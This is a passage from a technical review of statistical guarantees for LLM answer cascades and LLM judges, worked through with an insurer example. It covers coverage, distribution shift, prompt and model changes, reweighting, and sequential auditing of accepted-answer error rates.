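In practice the average error stayed just below the limit. With a 10% target and 1,000 random splits of 2,000 pairs, it was between 9.7% and 9.9% for all four judges on all three benchmarks. Coverage varied widely:

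| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.6% | 59.4% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.4% | 89.2% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50.2% | 98.3% | 55.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.3% | 93.5% | 58.3% |

Badshah and colleagues don't report how many splits met the target. With averages this close to 10%, many splits probably missed it. An insurer can avoid both problems by keeping the two-order score and setting the threshold with the exact binomial test.

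### Panels of judges

Several judges can also vote on the same pair. In *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue*, Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) calibrated such panels with conformal risk control, which limits the average error contribution. They collected human preferences for 1,800 pairs of chatbot replies, 600 from each of three dialogue datasets, and set the limit at 10%.

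Their best panel on most measures consists of three runs of one model, each with a different prompt. It accepts a verdict when at least two of the runs are confident and agree. The last column below shows the error contribution divided by the coverage.

| Dialogue dataset | Coverage | Error contribution | Accepted-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv, emotional support | 97.3% | 9.8% | 10% |
| MSC, social chat | 49.5% | 9.7% | 20% |
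| DREAM, everyday dialogue | 56.6% | 8.2% | 14% |

All three results satisfy the guarantee, but on MSC people disagreed with one in five of the accepted verdicts, compared with three in ten for a single judge on the same data. These rates are not comparable with the 90% agreement that Jung and colleagues certify on TL;DR.

The insurer has to calibrate the panel's final verdict. If it calibrates three models separately, each with its own 10% limit, and then lets them vote, the panel's error can exceed 10%. Three judges that are each wrong on 10 of 100 pairs cast 30 wrong votes. If these fall two to a pair, the majority is wrong on 15 pairs. In the study's experiments, the error contribution of panels of separately calibrated models was 11.8%, 13.9% and 15.4%.

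Cheng and colleagues fix the ratios between the judges' thresholds, then raise or lower all the thresholds together until the panel meets the limit. But they compute the ratios from the same labelled pairs they use for the final calibration, so the standard proof doesn't apply. The insurer should compute the ratios from separate data.

### Choosing among more than two answers

A judge may also have to pick the best of 5, 10 or 20 answers. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, by Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), splits this task into two steps. The first uses conformal prediction to find a number k such that people's favourite is among the judge's top k answers at least 90% of the time. In the second, the judge picks one answer from this shortlist if its lead over the runner-up is large enough, and otherwise abstains. A fixed sequence test sets the required lead so that at most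 10% of picks are wrong when the favourite is on the shortlist. The combined target is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% agreement.

Li and colleagues tested judges from several model families, up to OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. With ten candidate summaries per post, a cascade of Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B gave verdicts for 81% of TL;DR cases and met the target in 94.2% of splits. Without the shortlist, the same cascade gave verdicts for 63% of cases and met the target in 68.3% of splits.

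They explain the failures by the fact that, with many candidates, higher confidence no longer goes with higher agreement. This can't be the whole reason, because a fixed sequence test stays valid without that relationship and only loses coverage. Noise in the test sample could explain some of the misses, since each test half was only as large as the calibration half. By a rough normal approximation, a threshold that just passes would then appear to miss in nearly one split in five, but not in one in three.

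Some of the reported figures are also inconsistent. For GPT-OSS-120B alone on TL;DR, the best version without a shortlist had a mean agreement of 85% with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, yet it reportedly fell below 81% in 23.6% of splits. No distribution with that mean and standard deviation can have more than about 16% of its values below 81%, even allowing for rounding. Until someone reproduces these results, they are weak evidence both for the shortlist and against the simpler method.

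The 81% guarantee also assumes that the people's favourite is on the shortlist at least as often among accepted cases as among all cases. Li and colleagues checked this on their data and found it plausible. But the shortlist's 90% holds only on average over calibration sets, so the combined 81% isn't a true high-probability guarantee. An insurer that wants to use the shortlist can choose k on separate data and then run the exact test on the judge's final picks. That test relies on neither the assumption about accepted cases nor the shortlist's 90%.

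### Current judges make the same mistakes

All these tests of guarantees used models well behind the best of 2026. The newest judge was GPT-OSS-120B, from 2025. Newer judges could change the coverage and the value of escalating.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested more recent judges, though on a different task and without a formal guarantee. The judges graded 5,003 items against written criteria instead of comparing two answers. The language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, matched the human labels 70% to 80% of the time on the two datasets with yes-or-no criteria. Judges like these would have to abstain on many items to reach 90% agreement.

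The study also tested cascades that start with a *decision model*, a cheap model that returns only a probability for each permitted answer. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much, so these cascades could save a lot of money. But they were at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even when the thresholds were chosen using the human labels. With the vendors' more expensive models as the second stage, the largest gain was only 1.7 points.

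This is because the judges make the same mistakes. When the decision model Jev was confidently wrong, the language models repeated its answer in 96.0% of cases. Rao and Callison-Burch calculate that this would have happened in 50.3% of cases if the errors had been independent.

Shared mistakes reduce a cascade's coverage in two ways, but they don't invalidate a guarantee based on human labels. A stronger judge can't correct the first judge's confident errors, because the cascade has already accepted them. On the pairs that reach it, the stronger judge may make the same mistake as the first, so its threshold must be strict and the cascade abstains more often.

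However, they make it risky to let a stronger model label the calibration set. Nearly all of Jev's most confident errors would then count as correct, and the certificate would be little evidence of agreement with humans.

### What agreement with the majority leaves out

People tend to disagree more about the pairs on which a cascade abstains. Jung and colleagues asked three to five people to compare the answers in each of 600 ChatArena pairs. On average, 90.2% of the people sided with the majority on pairs the cascade accepted, compared with 81.5% on pairs where it abstained. The two groups of pairs did not differ significantly in how much the answers varied in length or how many words they shared, so the cascade wasn't simply abstaining on answers that looked alike.

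This is good behaviour for a judge, but it means that 90% agreement on accepted pairs is weak evidence of agreement on the rest. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) found the same link in a dataset where five people labelled each turn of a conversation. The model judge's performance closely followed agreement among the five, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns.

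A majority label also doesn't show how many people disagreed. Suppose the judge matches the majority on 90% of accepted pairs, and 90.2% of people side with the majority. If the judge's errors are unrelated to how divided people are, its verdict matches a randomly chosen person's about 82% of the time. The insurer would therefore be wrong to tell its staff that nine out of ten policyholders would agree with each verdict.

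ChatArena and Auto-J have only one human label per pair, so the guarantee there concerns agreement with the person who gave that label. Even a judge that always matched the majority would agree with these labels only about 90% of the time on pairs like the accepted ones, so strict targets can force a good judge to abstain. If people's departures from the majority are unrelated to the judge's errors, the guarantee is conservative, and 85% agreement with single labels would correspond to about 94% agreement with the majority. But if the annotator and the judge both like long answers more than most people do, agreement with the label overstates agreement with the majority.

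Badshah et al. and Cheng et al. left out all pairs that people rated as equally good, but the insurer can't do this in use because it doesn't know which pairs people would call a tie. If the judge accepts 100 pairs, of which 20 are ties, and matches people on 90% of the other 80, it agrees with people on 72 of the 100. To get a guarantee that covers ties, the insurer has to keep them in the calibration set and either count any verdict on them as an error or let the judge answer "tie". On Auto-J, which includes ties, GPT-4-turbo without abstention matched people on only 63.2% of pairs.

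### Rankings from accepted pairs

People often use judges to decide which of two systems is better, but high agreement on accepted pairs can be misleading here. Suppose the insurer compares its new prompt with the old one on 1,000 questions, and people would prefer each prompt's answer 500 times. The cascade accepts 600 pairs and abstains on the other 400. People prefer the new prompt's answer in 360 of the accepted pairs and 140 of the rest. Even if every accepted verdict matches human preference, the new prompt appears to win 60% to 40% on the accepted pairs.

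The errors that the guarantee allows can make this worse. At a 90% target, 60 of the 600 accepted verdicts may be wrong. If the new prompt produces longer answers and the judge is biased towards long answers, all 60 errors may favour the new prompt. It would then win 420 of 600 comparisons, or 70%, although people have no overall preference. The guarantee would still hold, because it limits only the number of errors and not which prompt they favour.

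The insurer can correct for the missing pairs by having people judge a random sample of them. If people judge 100 of the 400 abstained pairs and prefer the new prompt in 35, the insurer estimates the new prompt's overall win rate as 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 35% = 50%. Sampling only 100 pairs adds a standard error of about two percentage points. To find errors that favour one prompt, the insurer also needs human labels for a random sample of the accepted pairs and must count the errors for each prompt separately.

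## What breaks when prompts, models or users change

A 5% certificate applies only to the population that the calibration questions came from. The binomial test checks whether the sample contains few enough errors to rule out a true error rate R above 5% in that population. If the insurer then edits its prompt or gains a new group of customers, its accepted answers have a different error rate, R′, which the test doesn't bound. More labels from the original population make the estimate of R more precise but add no information about R′. The failure probability δ doesn't cover the difference either, because it only allows for unlucky samples from the original population.

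The average guarantee fails too, because its proof needs the next question to be exchangeable with the calibration questions.

What the insurer can do about a shift depends on what has changed.

| Change | What moves | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| New mix of users or topics | How often each kind of question arrives | The answer, score and mark for a given question |
| Edited prompt | The answers and the scores | The questions |
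| Model update | The scores, and usually the answers | The questions |
| New labelling standard | Which answers count as wrong | The questions, answers and scores |
| Users who adapt | The questions, in response to the pipeline | The models and prompts |

### A new mix of questions

Suppose 75% of the insurer's questions are easy and 25% are hard. At its threshold, the small model accepts 60% of the easy questions and gets 3% of those wrong. It accepts 20% of the hard ones and gets 23% of those wrong. Out of 2,000 questions, it accepts 900 easy ones, with 27 errors, and 100 hard ones, with 23 errors. The accepted answers are 90% easy and have an error rate of 50 / 1,000, or 5%.

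Then a storm leads users to ask more hard questions. The model, prompt and threshold stay the same, and so do the error rates for easy and for hard questions.

| Hard questions in the traffic | Accepted out of 2,000 | Hard share of accepted answers | Errors | Accepted-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1,000 | 10% | 50 | 5% |
| 50% | 800 | 25% | 64 | 8% |
| 75% | 600 | 50% | 78 | 13% |

The threshold reduces the effect of the change because it rejects most hard questions. When half of the traffic is hard, hard questions still make up only a quarter of the accepted answers. But each rise of 10 percentage points in that share adds 2 points to the error rate, which puts a pipeline that was exactly at its limit over it. The change also affects the large model's threshold. As the hard share of the traffic rises from 25% to 75%, the hard share of the questions that reach the large model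 rises from 40% to 86%.

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) measured how often such a change breaks a guarantee. They used ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 school science questions, with α at 10% and δ at 5%. They call their baseline conformal risk control, but it sets the threshold with the exact binomial bound. They calibrated it on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a mix of 50% hard, 33% medium and 17% easy questions. They judged difficulty by the model's own confidence score in one version and by a different model's score in another. The table gives the share of 500 random splits in which the test error exceeded 10%.

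| Model | Same mix | Harder mix, by own score | Harder mix, by another model's score | Separate thresholds, by another model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11% | 47% | 31% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9% | 32% | 36% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 15% | 39% | 7% |

The rates in the "same mix" column already exceed δ. Noise in the test half is a more likely cause than the one Salem and colleagues give, a loose bound on a small calibration set, because the binomial bound is valid at any sample size. This noise makes a threshold that only just passes appear to miss in about 12% of splits. The effect of the shift is the increase over the "same mix" rates. The misses were often small. With Qwen3-4B and its own score, the mean error rose from 7.0% to 9.9%, still just below the limit.

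### Certifying each group separately

The last column of the table comes from giving each difficulty group its own threshold. The overall error rate is an average of the groups' error rates, weighted by their shares of the accepted answers. A new mix of groups changes only those shares, and the average can't exceed the highest group rate, so if every group meets the 5% target, every mix does too. In the example, the hard group misses the target at its current threshold and needs a stricter one, while the easy group may be able to use a looser one.

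All the groups have to meet the target at once, so the insurer divides δ among them. With α at 5% and δ at 10%, a single threshold needs at least 45 accepted answers with no errors. Two groups need 59 each, and ten groups need 90 each, or 900 in total. A cascade of three models with ten groups has 30 thresholds, which need 3,360 error-free accepted answers in total.

The insurer can find these answers by sampling each group separately, because each test needs only a random sample from its own group. For a small group, this takes far fewer questions than sampling all traffic. If a group makes up 2% of questions and the model accepts 20% of them, collecting 90 accepted answers takes, on average, 22,500 questions drawn from all traffic but only 450 drawn from the group.

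The protection covers changes in the mix of groups but not changes within a group. If "damage abroad" is one group and its questions move from lost luggage to hospital bills, the group's error rate changes. The pipeline must also assign questions to groups by the same rule it used during calibration, though the groups need not match what people consider easy or hard.

Salem and colleagues' own method arranges the groups in a tree. It tries the threshold of the most specific group first and falls back on a broader group if the answer doesn't pass. The fallback loses part of the protection, because a broad group's threshold depends on the mix within it. The method also greatly reduces coverage. Without any shift, Qwen3-4B accepted 47.8% of questions with this method, compared with 84.9% with a single threshold.

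Most of the tree's safety came from accepting fewer questions. After the shift to harder questions, the tree accepted 35.0% of questions with Qwen3-4B, and in the difficulty group that fared worst the error exceeded 10% in 1.0% of splits. A single threshold strict enough to accept the same share had the same failure rate. However, Salem and colleagues could set that threshold only by checking how many test questions the tree accepted, so an operator would not know in advance how strict to make it.

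### An edited prompt

Salem and colleagues also calibrated Qwen3-4B with one prompt template, then tested two others with the same threshold. One asked for step-by-step reasoning and the other used formal academic wording. The target was again 10%.

| Template | Error, old threshold | Coverage, old threshold | Error, new threshold | Coverage, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 7.3% | 86.9% | 7.3% | 86.9% |
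| Formal | 7.8% | 90.0% | 7.8% | 90.0% |
| Reasoning | 20.3% | 67.4% | 6.7% | 36.0% |

The reasoning template raised the error to twice the limit, while the formal one barely changed it. Salem and colleagues attribute the rise to the reasoning template making the model less confident, even on questions it gets right. This can explain the lower coverage but not the higher error, because if the scores had only moved towards less confidence, the old threshold would have acted as a stricter one.

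The answers themselves must have gotten worse under the reasoning template. Accepted wrong answers alone made up 13.7% of all questions (0.674 × 20.3%), while with the default template the model gets only 12.6% wrong even when it answers everything.

Coverage fell by almost 20 points while the error rate nearly tripled, so an operator who watched only coverage could think the pipeline had become more cautious. The experiment used one model and one benchmark, so 20.3% may not be typical for prompt edits. But the insurer can't tell from the wording of an edit whether it will behave like the formal template or the reasoning one.

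The same applies to anything else in the model's input, such as retrieved documents, worked examples in a judge's prompt, or output format instructions.

### A silent model update

A provider can also update a model without changing its name. Suppose an update to the insurer's small model keeps every answer the same but replaces each confidence score with its square root. An answer that used to score 0.64 now scores 0.80 and passes the threshold.

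Before the update, the pipeline accepted 600 of 1,000 answers, 22 of which were wrong. Another 200 answers scored between 0.64 and 0.80, and 40 of those were wrong. The pipeline now accepts these too, so the error rate among accepted answers has risen from 3.7% to 7.8% (62 of 800). The model is no less accurate than before, and its score ranks answers exactly as well. The insurer could restore the old behaviour just by raising the threshold to 0.894.

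To check whether an update is this harmless, the insurer can run the new model on its stored calibration questions. Staff need to mark only the answers that changed, because the old marks still apply to the rest. The insurer then repeats the threshold search with the new scores. This saves marking work only if the stored questions still resemble current traffic.

Salem and colleagues studied a common update, storing the model's weights at lower precision to save memory. Going from 16 bits to 4 lowered accuracy by 2.8 to 3.7 points. After recalibration, coverage fell from 84.9% to 75.6% for Qwen3-4B and from 29.4% to 5.8% for Gemma-3-4B, while the average error stayed below 10%. Because the researchers set a new threshold at each precision, the results show that recalibration works on a compressed model, but not how the old threshold would have performed.

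In a cascade, an update to one model affects every threshold after it. If the small model starts to accept more of the easy questions, the questions that reach the large model are harder on average, and the large model's certificate no longer applies even though the large model hasn't changed. An update to the large model doesn't affect the small model's certificate.

### A new labelling standard

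Suppose the insurer's staff used to mark an answer right if it stated the correct rule, but its lawyers now require every answer to mention the filing deadline too. Of the 600 accepted calibration answers, 22 were wrong under the old standard, and another 30 leave out the deadline. The error rate therefore rises from 3.7% (22 / 600) to 8.7% (52 / 600). Monitoring the questions, answers and scores could not reveal this change, because all three are the same as before.

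This shift is also the easiest to repair, because the insurer already has the questions and answers. Staff mark the answers again under the new standard, and the insurer repeats the threshold search. The test remains valid as long as nobody developed the new standard by studying these same answers. Judge cascades have the same problem when new annotators or guidelines change which answers people prefer.

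Results on random labelling errors don't predict what happens when the marking standard gets stricter after calibration. When Salem and colleagues flipped 5% of the calibration marks at random, the calibration set looked worse than it was, so the pipeline became more cautious. Qwen3-4B's coverage fell from 84.9% to 56.6% and its error from 7.0% to 2.8%. If the standard gets stricter later, the old marks make the calibration set look better than it should.

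### Users who adapt

Users can also react to the pipeline. Suppose brokers notice that short questions worded like the insurer's website get an instant answer, while longer ones wait for a clerk. They start to word questions about complicated claims the same way. These questions get high scores, although the model answers them no better than before. A calibration set from before the launch can't contain them, because nobody had a reason to write them yet.

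Users can also raise the error rate without intending to. In the example with 2,000 questions, the small model accepted 1,000 and got 50 wrong. Suppose the 50 policyholders who got wrong answers notice the mistake, ask again and get the same wrong answer, while the others have no reason to return. The model has then accepted 1,050 questions with 100 errors, which raises the error rate from 5% to 9.5%.

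Recalibration helps less here than after a prompt edit, because the new threshold changes what users see and they may adapt again. The insurer should at least draw its new calibration questions from the pipeline's current traffic. It can then move the threshold in small steps, so the population it calibrates on stays close to the one the new threshold creates.

### Thresholds carried over to other data

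Several experiments have tested thresholds on data unlike the data used to set them. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) calibrated conformal prediction sets on one subject of the exam benchmark MMLU and tested them on another. They covered all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects, using 16 open models of the Llama-2 and Mistral-7B generation. The sets should have contained the right answer 90% of the time, but every model had pairs on which they fell well short, and for several models they fell short on more than half of the pairs. When a set omits the right answer, Conformal Cascade can accept a wrong one.

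Kasa and colleagues tested CopRoute's model order and its cutoff separately. When they reused a cutoff from another benchmark, the chance that every called model was wrong rose for all the routing methods they compared. Fresh calibration on the new benchmark restored the guarantee every time. Reusing only the order, with a fresh cutoff, kept the guarantee but required extra calls. At a 10% target, it added at most 2.1 calls per question among the four RouterBench datasets, but 24 to 43 on MuSR, where CopRoute's own order needs 12.7 calls in total. An operator can therefore reuse a system's ranking of its options and lose only efficiency, but has to set the threshold again.

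A threshold can also be too strict for new data. When Salem and colleagues calibrated on hard questions and tested on easy ones, the pipeline accepted almost nothing, although a threshold recalibrated on easy questions would have accepted all of them with an error of 0.8%. When they calibrated on easy questions and tested on hard ones, using another model's score to define difficulty, Qwen3-4B's error was 23.3% against a target of 10%.

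Jung and colleagues report a much better result for their cascade of judges. They randomly split ChatArena into two parts that shared no evaluated chatbots, calibrated on one and tested on the other. Over 1,000 runs at each target, the cascade met the target in at least 90.7% of runs, in line with a δ of 10%.

| Target agreement | Runs that met the target | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100% | 100% |
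| 75% | 92.5% | 91.4% |
| 80% | 90.8% | 72.1% |
| 85% | 91.0% | 55.4% |
| 90% | 90.7% | 31.8% |

Coverage at the 85% target was 63.2% without the shift, so the cost was about eight points.

The shift in this test was mild. The judges, their prompts and the source of the questions and human labels stayed the same, and only the chatbots that wrote the answers differed. The chatbots were divided at random, so neither part contained systematically newer or better ones. An insurer that calibrates a judge on last year's answers and then compares two versions of a much stronger assistant faces a harder test, because both answers may be good and people may disagree more about which is better.

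The averages in this experiment are also hard to reconcile with the success rates. At the 90% target, mean agreement was only 90.1%, yet nine in ten runs met the target. Either the runs barely differed or the few misses were much larger than the margins of the successful runs. But sampling noise alone should have spread the results by about a point, even if the test set held 2,600 pairs, half the dataset.

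### Weighting the old labels

If only the mix of questions has changed, the insurer can correct for it by giving more weight to calibration questions that have become more common. The weight of question x is a *likelihood ratio*,

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x),

where P_old and P_new are the chances of seeing x before and after the shift. When hard questions go from 25% to 75% of the traffic, each hard question gets a weight of 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 and each easy one a weight of 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3. The 900 accepted easy answers then count as 300 with 9 errors, and the 100 accepted hard answers count as 300 with 69 errors. The weighted error rate is 78 / 600 = 13%, which is the true rate after the shift.

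Reweighting the calibration sample to match new traffic requires *covariate shift*, which means that the mix of questions changes but each question is as likely as before to get a right answer. The sample must also contain every kind of question in the new traffic, because there is nothing to reweight for a kind with no examples.

The unequal weights also reduce the information in the sample, because the result now depends mostly on the 100 hard answers. A common measure of this information is the *effective sample size*, (Σw)² / Σw². For the 1,000 accepted answers in the example, it is 600² / 1,000 = 360, so their weighted error rate is about as uncertain as one from 360 unweighted answers.

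The exact binomial test doesn't apply to a weighted count, but the insurer in the example can still use the test by keeping each calibration question with a probability proportional to its weight. It keeps every hard question and, on average, one easy question in nine. The remaining accepted answers are independent draws from the new population, but there are only about 200 of the original 1,000, roughly 100 of each kind.

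With two known groups, the weights are easy to compute. For free text, the insurer can train a classifier to tell old questions from new ones. If both samples are the same size and the classifier gives a question a 75% chance of being new, the question's weight is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. The insurer doesn't need marks on the new questions for this, but the weights are only as accurate as the classifier's probabilities.

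Lin and colleagues estimate their weights in this way, after converting each question into 384 numbers that represent its meaning. Weighted conformal prediction also gives the future question a weight, which can be so large for an unusual question that the prediction set includes every option. Lin and colleagues replace this weight with the largest one in the calibration set. On the 272 pairs of subjects, the median share of sets that contained the right answer rose for all 16 models, but the sets became somewhat larger. For some pairs, the share was still below 90%.

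Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Certify or Refuse* that if the user knows only an upper limit on the weights, no procedure can reliably certify both an error limit and a minimum coverage across all shifts within that limit, however much data it has. They include minimum coverage because a method could otherwise meet the error limit by accepting almost nothing.

They then ran simulations in 1,024 settings. Their test certified a threshold in 583 settings with the true weights, but in only 8 settings with weights estimated for groups of questions fixed in advance. Neither version violated its guarantee in any setting, while a plug-in method without this guarantee significantly violated the joint requirement in 662. On real data, when Liu and colleagues moved from SQuAD, with questions about Wikipedia passages, to NewsQA, with questions about news articles, their test did not certify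 any threshold. A later diagnosis suggested that the required coverage was unattainable at that error limit anyway.

A modest number of new labels can give higher coverage than a large weighted sample of old ones. Salem and colleagues moved Llama-3.1-8B from MMLU-Pro to ARC Challenge and compared the coverage of several thresholds. Weighted MMLU-Pro labels gave 37.7% coverage. ARC labels alone gave 27.7% with 50 labels, 55.9% with 100 and 70.4% with 500. With 25 labels they couldn't certify any threshold, because a 10% error target with δ at 5% needs at least 29 accepted answers.

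### Bounds that grow with the distance

Another approach allows any change at all but assumes that it is small. The *total variation distance* between two populations is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. Let d be this distance for accepted answers and their marks, before and after the shift. "The answer is wrong" is one such event, so

R′ ≤ R + d.

If d could be as large as 2 points, the insurer has to certify 3% in order to promise 5%, just as it did to allow for marking mistakes. If d could reach 5 points, no threshold can pass.

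The bound is loose because it allows for the worst case, in which every new accepted answer is wrong and replaces a right one. When the accepted answers go from 90% easy to an even mix of easy and hard, d is 40 points and the bound is 45%, but the true rate is 13%.

Lin and colleagues prove a finer version for prediction sets, in which calibration questions that resemble the new ones count more towards the distance. If the model's scores behave similarly on similar questions, the bound can stay tight even when the two domains look different overall. But the distance depends on the scores of the right answers in the new domain, so it can't be measured without knowing those answers. An operator who states such a bound is therefore making an assumption about d, which may be reasonable after a small edit but can't be confirmed from the old calibration set.

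### One threshold for several prompts

If the insurer knows which changes to expect, it can calibrate for the worst of them. Suppose it has three prompt templates and may switch between them. It runs all three on the calibration questions, computes one p-value per template for each threshold, and uses the largest. A fixed sequence test on these largest p-values then finds a threshold that meets the target under every template. As with separate limits for each stage, δ doesn't have to be divided among the templates.

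If a threshold accepts 600 answers under each of three templates, with 18, 21 and 31 errors, the third count exceeds the usual limit of 22. The insurer then has to use a stricter threshold for all three templates. Staff also have to mark up to three answers per question. In the experiment by Salem and colleagues, the reasoning template would have determined the threshold for the default and formal templates. An operator who always knows which template is in use should instead certify a separate threshold for each.

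The same procedure works for populations. The insurer can collect one sample from a quiet month and one from the week after a storm, and require a threshold to pass on both. A threshold that does so also holds for every mixture of the two, by the weighted-average argument. This suits a pipeline that can't detect whether a week is quiet or follows a storm.

The guarantee does not cover a fourth template. To make a claim about future templates in general, the insurer would have to use templates as its sampling units. If it drew 22 at random from all the templates it might ever use and knew that every one met the target, it could conclude with 90% confidence that at least 90% of such templates meet it. But real edits are not random draws, because people write them in response to the most recent problem.

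### Why old labels can't be enough

Each of these corrections assumes some limit on how future data can differ from past data. Weighting assumes that the model is as likely as before to answer any given question correctly. Distance bounds assume a limit on the total change, and worst-case calibration covers only a specified list of prompts and populations. Without some such assumption, no method can certify a threshold from old marked answers and new unmarked questions.

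To see why, compare a next month in which nothing changes with one in which the insurer raises the deductible on every policy and the small model keeps quoting the old amount with the same confidence. The policyholders' questions, the model's answers, the scores and the calibration set are identical in both cases, so any procedure that uses only these data must choose the same threshold. If that threshold accepts questions about deductibles, the model's answers to them are right if nothing changes and wrong if the deductible rises. The only way to tell the two cases apart is to check whether some of the new answers are correct.

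## Checking and resetting a threshold in use

Once the cascade is running, each escalated question gets a second answer from the large model or a clerk, and staff can compare that answer with the small model's draft. Accepted drafts go straight to the policyholder, and nobody checks them afterwards. The guarantee concerns accepted answers, so the insurer gets no feedback on the errors that count against the 5% target.

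A cascade that learns only from escalated questions can miss such errors indefinitely. Fanconi and van der Schaar adjust their thresholds in use, assuming the correct answer becomes available whenever the cascade sends a question to the human expert. For accepted answers, their objective uses the model's calibrated probability of being right instead of a check against the correct answer. If the small model confidently quotes an outdated deductible, the question never reaches the expert, and the objective still treats the answer as likely to be right. Complaints help only a little, because a policyholder who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain.

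The insurer therefore needs a *random audit* of accepted answers. Suppose 10,000 questions arrive each week, the small model accepts 6,000, and staff mark 100 of those. A computer should pick the 100 at random, regardless of score, topic or complaints, so that each audited answer is as likely to be wrong as any other accepted answer that week. At $1 a mark, the audit costs $100 a week.

### What the unmarked data can show

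The insurer can track the escalation rate and the distribution of scores very precisely without any marks. With 10,000 questions a week, the standard error of a 40% escalation rate is half a percentage point, so a move to 43% stands out within a week. A new mix of questions or a silent model update may have caused such a move.

Neither measure shows whether the error rate has changed. In the deductible example, both stay the same while errors increase. They can also change when errors haven't increased. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and then distorted the images in several ways. Shifting the digit arguably looked mildest to a person, but it was the only distortion that consistently reduced accuracy. They conclude that an alarm should respond to a rise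 in errors, not to every change in the data.

*Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) recommends checking whether the expected mix of questions matches the mix in the labelled set used to set the routing rules. If it doesn't, the insurer has good reason to audit more answers for a few weeks, but this check can't replace the audit.

### Why a weekly test raises false alarms

Suppose the true accepted-error rate is exactly 5%, and the insurer raises an alarm whenever it finds 10 or more errors among the week's 100 audited answers. The chance of a false alarm is 2.8% in any one week, but the chance of at least one over 52 weeks is 1 − (1 − 0.028)^52, or about 77%.

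*Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) measured the same effect in simulated rankings of six equally good models. Standard tests with a nominal error rate of 5% gave a wrong result in about 3% to 4% of runs when checked once, at a time fixed in advance. When checked 200 times per run, they gave a wrong result in 30% to 51% of runs. A test designed for continuous checking gave a wrong result in 1.6%.

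The insurer could keep the chance of a false alarm over the year below 10% by making its weekly test stricter, so that it raises an alarm only when there are at least 13 errors in a week. But if the true error rate rose to 9%, that would happen in only 11% of weeks, so the insurer would wait about nine weeks on average for an alarm.

### A test that allows continuous checking

A *sequential test* combines the evidence from all weeks and stays valid however often the insurer checks it. The simplest version reverses BARGAIN's running number so that it grows when the error rate is too high. To detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10%, the insurer starts the number at 1 and multiplies it by 0.10/0.05 = 2 for each wrong answer and by 0.90/0.95 ≈ 0.947 for each right one.

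At a true error rate of 5%, the average factor is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1, and at lower rates it is below 1. As in BARGAIN, the chance that the number ever reaches 10 is therefore at most 10%. This holds even if the error rate varies from week to week, as long as it never exceeds 5%.

Suppose staff find 9 errors among the first 100 audited answers. The number becomes 2⁹ × 0.947⁹¹, or about 3.7. Another 9 errors in the second week multiply it by 3.7 again, to about 14, so the insurer raises the alarm. The weekly test with a limit of 10 would not have raised an alarm in either week.

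With factors of 2 and 0.947, the number tends to grow only when the error rate is above about 7.2%, so a steady rate of 6% would probably go unnoticed. The insurer can also track a second number with factors of 1.5 and 0.974, which tends to grow when the rate is above about 6.2%, and raise the alarm when the average of the two numbers reaches 10. A test based on this average is also valid.

A long quiet period is a bigger problem. Each week with 5 errors multiplies the first number by 0.19, so after ten such weeks it is about 0.00000006. If the error rate then doubles to 10%, the number takes about nine weeks to reach 10, compared with just over one week from a fresh start.

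Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a standard remedy of starting new tests at regular intervals and raising an alarm when any of them does. The insurer can get the same result by resetting the number to 1 whenever it is below 1 at the start of a week. This changes the guarantee, because endless new tests will eventually produce a false alarm. With weekly resets and an alarm level of 100, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 100 weeks. A rise to 10% would still trigger the alarm in two to three weeks.

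One test raises an alarm when a lower bound on the error rate since launch exceeds an upper bound on the error rate before launch plus a tolerance. The lower bound holds at all times at once with a chosen probability. An operator with a fixed target, such as 5%, can compare the lower bound with that target instead. The test also works when the marks showing which outputs were wrong arrive late or in batches.

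When the error rate changes over time, the lower bound applies to its average since launch, which reacts slowly. If the rate jumps to 10% after 40 weeks at 4%, the average takes another eight weeks to reach 5%, even before allowing for sampling noise.

### Adding a model's marks to the audit

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends this test to use marks from a model alongside a few from people. Suppose a judge model marks 1,500 accepted answers and labels 4% of them as wrong. On the 100 audited answers, the judge finds 3 errors and staff find 6. The judge therefore underestimates the error rate by 3 percentage points on the audited answers, so the corrected estimate is 4% + (6% − 3%) = 7%. This estimate is right on average however bad the judge is. A good judge reduces its variance, so the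 alarm can come sooner.

They tested the method on a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, answering questions from several benchmarks. Each time step had one human label and 15 unlabelled questions. They began to add harder questions at step 200, and the average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 530 with human labels alone and at about step 500 with the judge added. It came at step 450 with GPT-4.1, the strongest judge they tried, and at step 509 with the weakest, a model with 3 billion parameters.

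These savings are modest, and the tests allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, so a stricter limit would mean longer waits. The judge may help even less in a cascade. If it shares the small model's confident mistakes, as did the judges that Rao and Callison-Burch tested, it marks most of the accepted errors as right, and detecting them depends almost entirely on the human marks.

### Letting the threshold adjust itself

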